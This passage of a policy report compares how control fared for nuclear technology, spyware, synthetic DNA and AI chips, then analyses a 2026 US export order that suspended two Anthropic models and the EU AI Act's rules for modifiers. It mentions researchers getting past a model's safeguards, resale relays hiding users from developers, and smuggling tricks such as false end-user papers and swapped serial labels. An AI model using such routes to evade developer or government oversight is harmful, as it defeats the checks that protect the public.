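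Gheorghe thinks great powers can build such cartels when they are few and their rivalry is mild. She predicts that nuclear weapons should have spread fastest in the early Cold War, more slowly after the United States and the Soviet Union began cooperating on export rules in 1975, and hardly at all while the United States was the only great power.

The number of new nuclear states in each period fits Gheorghe's argument. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the 30 years from 1945 to 1974, or about one every four years. Two more did so in the 16 years to 1990. In the next 24 years, one state acquired them and South Africa gave its weapons up. But three periods are a small sample, and other things changed between them, including the arrival of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By Gheorghe's list, the market contributed to eight of the ten weapons programmes, all except the early American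 and British ones. Without those two, the early count falls to five, which is still the highest of the three periods.

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, explains sensitive nuclear assistance by the supplier's strategic position. A country that could send its army into the buyer's region has more to lose if the buyer gets the bomb, so it should be less willing to help. Both explanations can be partly right, because a government may refuse to arm a neighbour and still compete hard for customers further away.

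Governments are also easier to organise than companies. Gheorghe counts countries, not firms, as suppliers because a firm needs its government's permission to export nuclear technology. Her theory is much less informative about goods that firms can sell without a licence. Reactors and enrichment plants are also hard to resell. If the product were easy to copy, every buyer could become a supplier, and a cartel would have to keep admitting new members. In *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe expects future regulators to struggle when there are many great powers and their rivalry is intense.

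Deborah Avant's *The Market for Force* (2005) studies a different division, between those who use violence and those who pay for it. Delivery is private when a government hires a company to train or fight for it, and financing is private when a company or charity pays for security forces, as Shell did in Nigeria's oil region. The two can occur together.

Avant separates three questions that people often combine under "control": whether an armed force can do its job, who decides how to use it, and whether its conduct fits the values of the society around it. Hiring a skilled company may improve performance while giving the legislature less say, because officials can act without sending the national army and contracts are harder for outsiders to examine. A private financier can influence which places get protection without giving any orders. Avant concludes that markets redistribute control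 over force, and that the result can be better by one of her measures and worse by another.

How well a government can control a company it hires depends largely on the government's own strength. A capable state can write clear contracts, check the work and punish a company that breaks the terms. A weak state may need the company's help more but is less able to supervise it. Other buyers also have little influence over a company with many customers, unless those customers demand the same standards.

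### When leaks don't spread a capability

The recipient of a leak may be unable to use it, though the calculation for 40 holders counts any leak as a failure. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires organisations to change how they work. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require such change, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but still requires a good deal of organisational change. Horowitz finds that older armed groups with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

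Part of the organisational barrier is tacit skill, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. A new crew with a stolen manual for a carrier's flight deck still couldn't land aircraft at night. If only one leak in ten reached someone who could use the secret, the chance of a harmful leak among the 40 holders would fall from 55% to about 8%. With 200 holders it would still be 33%, so the need for skill lowers the risk, but the risk still grows with the number of holders.

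Horowitz applied his theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity, which are general-purpose technologies, and expected it to spread quickly where commercial companies drive its development and more slowly in specialised military uses. On his theory, an AI system that replaced a scarce human skill would weaken one of the main barriers to diffusion, because the recipient would no longer have to train or recruit people with that skill. Any attack that used people or equipment on a large scale would still require money and organisation.

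Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many global networks look decentralised but send most of their traffic through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off, the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012. The banks kept their accounts and customers but lost the usual way of arranging international payments.

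A chokepoint lets one holder block thousands of transactions, so it is a strong control in series as long as users have no other route. A government needs legal authority and administrative skill to use it. Using it gives the targets a reason to build an alternative, and other countries may join them if they fear being next. Frequent use may therefore split a network with one hub into several competing networks, and a user would need only one of them to accept him.

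A chokepoint works best when its targets need ongoing access. A bank cut off from SWIFT has trouble with its next payment, but someone who has already downloaded a file doesn't need the network again.

### The case for dividing control

Most of these arguments treat the spread of a capability as the main danger. Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), gives equal weight to the danger that whoever controls a capability will abuse it. He argues that people are insecure when nobody restrains their neighbours or when nobody restrains their ruler. He prefers an arrangement he calls negarchy, in which holders of power restrain each other and no single ruler stands above them. His leading example is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and the constitution divided authority over war.

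Deudney worries that nuclear weapons undermine such restraint at home. A leader who may have only minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a legislature, so one person has to decide. Keeping the weapons in few hands reduces the risk of a leak, but not the risk that this leader judges badly.

Deudney's argument supports control in series over the use of force, where several holders must agree before anyone acts. It doesn't support giving each holder its own weapon to use as it likes, and he favours nuclear arms control. The restraint works only if each holder can block the others. Control isn't actually divided if one holder can act before the rest find out, or if all of them answer to the same party.

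Elinor Ostrom defended divided control on practical grounds. She and her colleagues studied polycentric governance, in which many authorities make decisions partly independently of each other. In the 1970s they compared police departments in American cities and found that small and medium-sized departments often served similar neighbourhoods better than large ones. Large departments were better at some specialised services, such as crime laboratories, so the best arrangement combined units of different sizes.

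In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. The successful ones usually had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. Local people knew the conditions and could try different rules, and one community's mistake did not ruin the others.

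That last advantage disappears when a single failure affects everyone. A village that sets its fishing limit too high bears most of the loss itself and can lower the limit next season, whereas a laboratory that releases a dangerous pathogen harms people who had no part in its rules. Small penalties for a first offence suit a farmer who takes too much water, but are a poor fit for an act that needs to happen only once to harm everyone. Members of Ostrom's communities also had a strong reason to watch each other, because they all depended on the resource. Cooperation is harder to explain when some holders profit from failure, as on Anarchia.

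The case for polycentric control is therefore more convincing for monitoring and for rules that holders can revise than for custody of something anyone can copy. Several independent inspectors may catch what one would miss, and none of them needs the power to release what they inspect. A sole regulator is a possible source of common-mode failure, since a bribe or a mistaken theory in its office would affect every site.

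Bostrom and colleagues also see a difficulty in getting holders to act together, because rules that help groups coordinate also help groups that do harm. The public may be safer if each boss in a criminal cartel can wreck it by walking out. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access presumably opposed publication, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a vote might have to include people who had no access but had a stake in the result.

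Ellsberg's case is a good argument for letting one person expose misconduct without the others' consent, because the Pentagon Papers were evidence of what a government had done. It doesn't support letting one person release a weapon design, which readers could use. An organisation can therefore let any employee report wrongdoing to an outside body and still require two people to open the safe where it keeps such designs.

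## How has divided control fared for other dangerous technologies?

Governments were trying to control technologies that pass through brokers, workshops and distributors long before AI developers dealt with resellers. Investigators have some idea of how much nuclear equipment, commercial spyware, synthetic DNA and how many AI chips got past the controls, though some of their estimates are much more reliable than others.

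### Nuclear technology and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Enrichment uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that increase the share of the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Khan and his suppliers later marketed centrifuge designs, complete enrichment plants and a weapon design to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

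Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*. Khan spread the work among several countries. Dawn reported that a Malaysian company, SCOPE, contracted to make 14 kinds of aluminium component, up to about 15% of the parts Libya needed, and that workshops in Turkey made motors and their drive electronics. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged the transport. His company received the Malaysian parts and loaded them onto a German ship bound for Libya, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*.

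This division of labour made the purpose of each order hard to see. Malaysia's prime minister may have been right when he said in February 2004 that the company couldn't make any complete component of a nuclear weapon, but the network only needed it to make parts.

The main barrier was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries that monitor sales of sensitive equipment. The network got around it by using false end-user documents to send components to places with weak export laws, such as Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, and then secretly shipping them on, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. The United States and its allies had many hints of the trade in the 1980s and 1990s but failed to stop it. The CIA eventually infiltrated the Malaysian manufacturer, and in October 2003 officials removed centrifuge parts from the ship BBC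 China in the Italian port of Taranto. This was the factory's fourth shipment, so the first three had presumably got through.

Libya then gave up its weapons programme, which led investigators to more of the network. But the Libyan plant needed rotors, motors and electronics, so losing one kind of part could hold up everything else, whereas a relay customer needs only one working relay.

Many countries have since tightened their export controls, according to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments, had made 11 interceptions by mid-2005, but it is hard to judge its success without knowing how many shipments got past. The initiative began five months before the BBC China seizure, so it was not a response to that case. But Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited a later study by the International Institute for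 Strategic Studies, said Iran had built a buying network at least as large as Khan's, according to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*. The Independent Institute noted that some of Khan's associates had also escaped the police and could go back into business.

*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) explains why breaking up one network might not be enough. Older controls were designed to stop technology leaking from companies and state programmes in advanced countries. Braun and Chyba were more worried about "second-tier" proliferation, in which developing countries trade with each other. The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with the Nuclear Genie* takes from their article the point that tighter controls in Europe and America were no longer enough once Pakistan could supply enrichment technology.

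Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons after fifty years of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a record that *Durable institution under fire?* calls remarkable. Export controls are not the only reason. Miller (2024) argues that the American government used both coercion and reassurance with allies that considered building a bomb. This reduced the number of buyers, regardless of what suppliers did.

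The comparison with AI breaks down because centrifuge parts had to be shipped, so officials could seize them, while a thief could copy a model's weights over a network. The weapon design that Khan sold is a closer parallel, since a buyer could copy it too. But anyone who had the design would still need enriched uranium to build the weapon, whereas someone who has a model's weights needs only computers, which are easy to rent.

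### Commercial spyware

Spyware secretly collects messages, location and other data from someone's phone or computer. Many governments can't build it themselves, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* brief gives this as one reason they buy it on the open market.

A spyware vendor may buy software flaws from suppliers, raise money from investors and reach a foreign government through a reseller or broker. The Atlantic Council says vendors often use networks of holding companies, investors and partners to hide what they do. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), which focuses on intermediaries, found that they made possible some deals that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented, according to a summary in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). A government that can't buy from a vendor directly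 may therefore be able to buy the same product from a broker in another country.

The Atlantic Council's first study of the spyware market covered 435 entities in 42 countries, according to American University's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them*. Its next study covered 561 entities in 46 countries, according to beSpacific's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025), which reposts the start of an article from The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

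That is a rise of 29%, but the market didn't necessarily grow by 29%. The entities include individuals, holding companies and former employees' ventures as well as vendors. Researchers who keep looking will also find older companies they had missed. The Record reports that four new vendors, ten new suppliers and seven new resellers and brokers emerged in 2024. Those 21 make up a sixth of the 126 additional entities.

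The United States has done much to restrict spyware companies, but by 2024 it had also become the largest source of investors in them. The Record counted 31 American investors that year, up from 11 the year before, compared with 26 in Israel and 12 in Italy. Schneier, in *Surveying the Global Spyware Market*, quotes the Atlantic Council's report as giving 12 American investors in the first study and 20 new ones in 2024, which would make 32 rather than 31.

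American sanctions did not keep all of that money out. In 2021 the Commerce Department put Saito Tech, which makes the spyware Candiru, on its Entity List. Companies on this list face strict licensing requirements for American exports and damage to their reputation. The American firm Integrity Partners still invested in Saito Tech in 2025. Export restrictions don't in themselves forbid investment, and a bad reputation may make a company cheap to buy. This one deal doesn't show that sanctions failed generally, because they may have deterred other investors, and we can't count how many.

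The Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort that Britain and France began in 2024, relies on voluntary commitments to curb irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. The Atlantic Council's second count of companies covers 2024, which is too early to show any effect. A change in the number of companies also wouldn't show whether governments had stopped using spyware against journalists.

Spyware customers usually want a finished tool because they lack the people to make one. A capable AI model could supply some of the missing skill, so a government with access to such a model might no longer need a vendor or broker. Controls on spyware companies would then not restrict that government.

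### Synthetic DNA

A biologist can order DNA from a company, which can often make and mail a gene-length piece within about a week. The company can screen the order before making the DNA, much as a safeguard classifier can screen a prompt.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily for years. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced a screening scheme in 2009, and the US health department published guidance in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Companies that follow the guidance check that the customer is legitimate and look for dangerous sequences in the order. The guidance had not changed by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's production capacity,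 but nobody knew what share of DNA orders suppliers screened.

Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the screening by ordering fragments related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. According to an opinion article in DC Journal, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Only one supplier detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Esvelt writes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that getting the fragments was surprisingly easy, even from companies that check their orders.

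Suppliers inside the consortium did about as poorly in the test as those outside it. Members shipped in 92% of cases and the others in 96% (24 of 25), a difference too small to matter in a sample of this size. The 80% figure therefore measures how much of the industry has promised to screen, and is weak evidence of how well the screening works. The test doesn't show that the buyers could have made a virus, because that also takes laboratory skill.

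Suppliers also have trouble learning from each other's mistakes. Most built their own screening systems, with different methods and lists of dangerous sequences, so a fault that one company finds may remain in all the others' systems. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers found that several screening tools missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The tools' makers jointly developed a patch and sent it to the suppliers that used their software. The patched tools caught most of the test cases but still missed some.

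This is probably the most useful precedent here for AI developers, because it shows that competitors can fix a shared weakness without first merging or waiting for a law. The fix also depended on common software, which had exposed every supplier that used it to the same fault. A supplier with its own system would have had to write its own repair.

DNA suppliers have two advantages over companies that sell AI models. They can hold a suspicious order for days while they call the customer, whereas an AI service has to answer within seconds. They also need a delivery address, but a relay customer doesn't have to give the AI developer any address.

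### AI chips

The US government has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designs most of these chips and sells them to server builders, which supply cloud companies and distributors around the world. Exporters don't need a licence to send such hardware to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A smuggler can therefore buy servers for a supposed customer in either country and forward them to China.

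Estimates of chip smuggling to China have risen quickly. In a 2023 study, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, because newer chips are more powerful.

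| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Plausibly low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

If Epoch AI's central figure is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

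Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first tracked chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch AI added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and the press, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for false claims and chips that never arrived, and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second started from the market inside China. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, with an allowance for buyers who don't use sellers, and gave 700,000.

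Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators have found. If they know of 150,000 chips that certainly reached China, the total is about 188,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80% with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Smuggled servers may be easier or harder to find than hidden income, and no one has data to show which.

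The agreement between the two estimates is only partly reassuring, because they share some cases and press reports, and the market calculation builds on CNAS's earlier model. Averaging them narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are at least partly independent. The total also depends heavily on two allegations, which account for 89% of the 282,000.

According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI quotes, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

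The other is the case against three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors give no other figure for the diversion, so reports that the men smuggled $2.5 billion of servers overstate the charges.

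The same case shows how inspections can fail. The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and moved serial-number labels onto them to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and, later, the Commerce Department. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong.

Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The third man remained a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

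A week before Sun's plea, the FBI's investigation of a smaller seller led to another arrest. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork and freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. They allege that one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another American case, an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand.

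Prosecutions may not deter many smugglers yet. In June 2026 a court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported deals, while the US export control agency had $55 million a year for enforcement. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can advertise.

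Still, the controls have made chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI lists one seller who charged $103 million for chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, and another who charged $230 million for chips worth $180 million. Smugglers have to pay for every chip, but relay operators don't have to pay for every token, so relays undercut the official price.

Chinese companies can also use the chips without importing them. Epoch AI left out computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, because American rules generally allow such rentals. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned American companies, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. An export rule wouldn't apply to the initial sale to the American companies, because the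 buyers were in the United States.

Chips are a poor analogy for model weights. A smuggler who wants to supply twice as much computing power has to move twice as many chips, with twice as many chances of getting caught, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

### Comparing the four

The table sets the four technologies beside the two ways of getting an AI model. The entries are rough judgements.

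| Technology | Cost of another copy | Traceability | Suppliers | Skill the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear enrichment | Very high | Cargo is visible, but papers can be false | Few governments, many workshops | Very high |
| Commercial spyware | Low, until someone repairs the flaws it uses | Poor, because brokers and holding companies hide the parties | Many vendors and resellers | Low, since the vendor provides it |
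| Synthetic DNA | Low for a trained laboratory | Orders have a name and an address | Dozens | High |
| AI chips | Buyers can't copy them | Serial numbers, which smugglers can fake | One dominant designer, many resellers | Moderate |
| AI access through an account | Each answer needs further access | The developer sees the account but perhaps not the user | Few developers, many resellers | Low |
| AI weights | Almost nothing | None after a download | Few developers, then anyone with a copy | Moderate |

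Control has lasted longest for nuclear weapons, which are expensive to copy, hard to build and hard to ship unnoticed. Those features probably helped, but American pressure and protection also discouraged some allies from wanting a bomb. No government has offered would-be users of AI hacking tools anything comparable in return for not using them.

Having few chip makers didn't guarantee control. Nvidia dominates its market, but chips still leaked through the many companies that buy and resell servers. AI developers are also few and also sell through other companies, so they could have the same problem.

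Records that identify the buyer were useful only when somebody compared them with an independent source. In the Super Micro case, serial-number labels allegedly fooled inspectors. The gap at Megaspeed appeared because investigators could check import records against an inventory. The equivalent check for a relay would compare the developer's account data with evidence from the payment company or the hosting provider, but no single party normally has both.

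How easily a technology can be copied largely determines what enforcement can achieve after a leak. Seizing the BBC China's cargo kept those centrifuge parts from Libya, and breaking up a chip-smuggling ring stops its later shipments. Closing a relay's accounts can interrupt future use, but an arrest can't retrieve copies of leaked model weights.

A DNA supplier's mistake does little harm if the customer lacks the skill to use the DNA, but spyware vendors sell the skill along with the tool. An AI model that writes working exploits similarly provides both.

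These four cases can't establish a rule. Four features that are each either favourable or unfavourable can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Nuclear weapons differ from the other three in nearly every feature, so no one can tell which feature explains the different outcome. The cases are also well known partly because someone was caught or published an alarming test, whereas a control that quietly discouraged buyers would leave much less to study.

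"Lasting" also means something different in each case. Nuclear historians count nuclear-armed states, the Atlantic Council counts companies, and Epoch AI estimates computing power. If historians counted shipments of centrifuge parts instead, the nuclear record would look considerably worse.

Esvelt's DNA test comes closest to an experiment, because his laboratory gave 38 suppliers a similar challenge and counted the results. Wu and colleagues' relay tests were similar but used only harmless questions. A developer could fill this gap by testing its own authorised resellers with requests that its classifiers should block and applicants that its identity checks should refuse.

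## Which rules and counter-measures reach the whole chain, and at what cost?

A rule covers a whole supply chain only if it takes effect at a point that every route passes through. For a model whose developer keeps the weights, that point is the servers that run it. In June 2026 a US government order took effect there, and Anthropic switched off two models for every customer worldwide.

### The order of 12 June

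Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday it received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that he required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

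Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can use one to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

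The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

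Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Even with more time, a passport check would not have been enough. The legal definition of a foreign national excludes lawful permanent residents, so a German engineer who was a permanent resident in Texas could use Fable 5, but a German visitor to the same office could not, though both carry German passports. A check that misclassified one user in a thousand would also make 100,000 mistakes among 100 million users, and letting any foreign national through could be an offence.

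Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had a similar problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a company might make a deemed export if its internal tools automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. Many companies would have had to find out which of their tools called Fable 5, and for whom. Anthropic suspended access to the models itself, so these companies did not have to check nationalities.

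The shutdown must have reached the relays too, because a relay can hide a customer's name and country but can't forward requests to a model that nobody is running. As a test of central control, the order succeeded where region rules and identity checks have not, because it did not try to tell users apart.

The order did not cover other developers' models. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. But if the results are right, the order removed one source of an ability that people could still get elsewhere, including from a company outside American control.

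Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. Weakness in the safeguards had prompted the order, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong both before and after the company added a new classifier.

### How access came back

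Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted it for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. This order makes sense administratively, though not by risk, because Mythos 5 already had a short list of customers whom officials could approve by name, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

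The list of approved organisations covered American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models that day, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered earlier access for government testers and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

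### Is sending a prompt an export?

Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so lawyers doubted that export law covers their use of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the agency did not already have it.

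The government's best reply is probably that access is a slow way of transferring the technology, because enough answers can carry part of a model's ability into another model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the export rules, potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. The rules also exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

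That comparison is fair for someone who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet. It is less convincing for a company with 25,000 accounts, since Anthropic alleges large-scale extraction. But the order did not distinguish between the two.

The essay also discusses a narrower theory from law professor Alan Rozenshtein, under which a single model answer might count as controlled technology if somebody needs it to make a controlled item. This theory fits the danger better, because a working exploit is more like a weapon part than chatbot access is. But Lutnick did not rely on it in his letter, and applying it would require developers to judge the legal status of each answer before sending it.

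Another difficulty is that Lutnick applied the order's licence requirement to foreigners of every nationality, although one of the two provisions he cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The other provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and comes with a consultation process. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process and whether the government had tested competing models by the same standard.

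No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a small American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and the developer would have no ruling to rely on.

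### The government as gatekeeper

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order with a much gentler procedure. Developers could volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, and officials would help choose the "trusted partners" who received it early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

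OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said it didn't want this to become the normal way to release models (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July after further testing, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026).

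CNBC then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House would decide which companies received new models early, through a programme called Gold Eagle (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reposted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). A White House official denied this and said that the companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases.

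Later events don't fully support either version. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each published application rules under which they decide on most applicants themselves. The government has a published role only in Anthropic's highest tier, for work on systems such as power grids. It may have more influence in private, especially since Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

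The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also complained of a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The centre's main worry is favouritism. Officials who choose early recipients in secret could give a model to one political party's committee and not the other's, or hold back a product that competes with a friend's.

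The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan's sources said that the framework defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk", and that it seemed to leave out open-weight models. If so, the reviews don't cover the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

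Government approval means an applicant needs permission from officials as well as the developer. Officials have intelligence that companies lack, so they could catch an applicant whom the developer had misjudged. But their approval does nothing to stop outsiders from getting in through a contractor, as happened with Mythos Preview in April, unless officials also examine every supplier and its staff. Adding a second veto also means that more defenders are wrongly refused access.

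### Who counts as a modifier in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

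A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also become a provider. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only its own changes, so it can add to the existing documentation rather than rewrite it. If it has modified a model with systemic risk, it also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

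An example shows how high this line is. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the line for a modifier is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so full fine-tuning of a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 1/17,000 of the threshold. The company would have to train on almost 17 trillion tokens to reach it, as much text as a developer might use to train a large model from scratch.

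Modifiers often don't know how much computing went into the original model. In that case, the guidelines let them use a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The lower threshold is still about 55 times the computing used in the example run.

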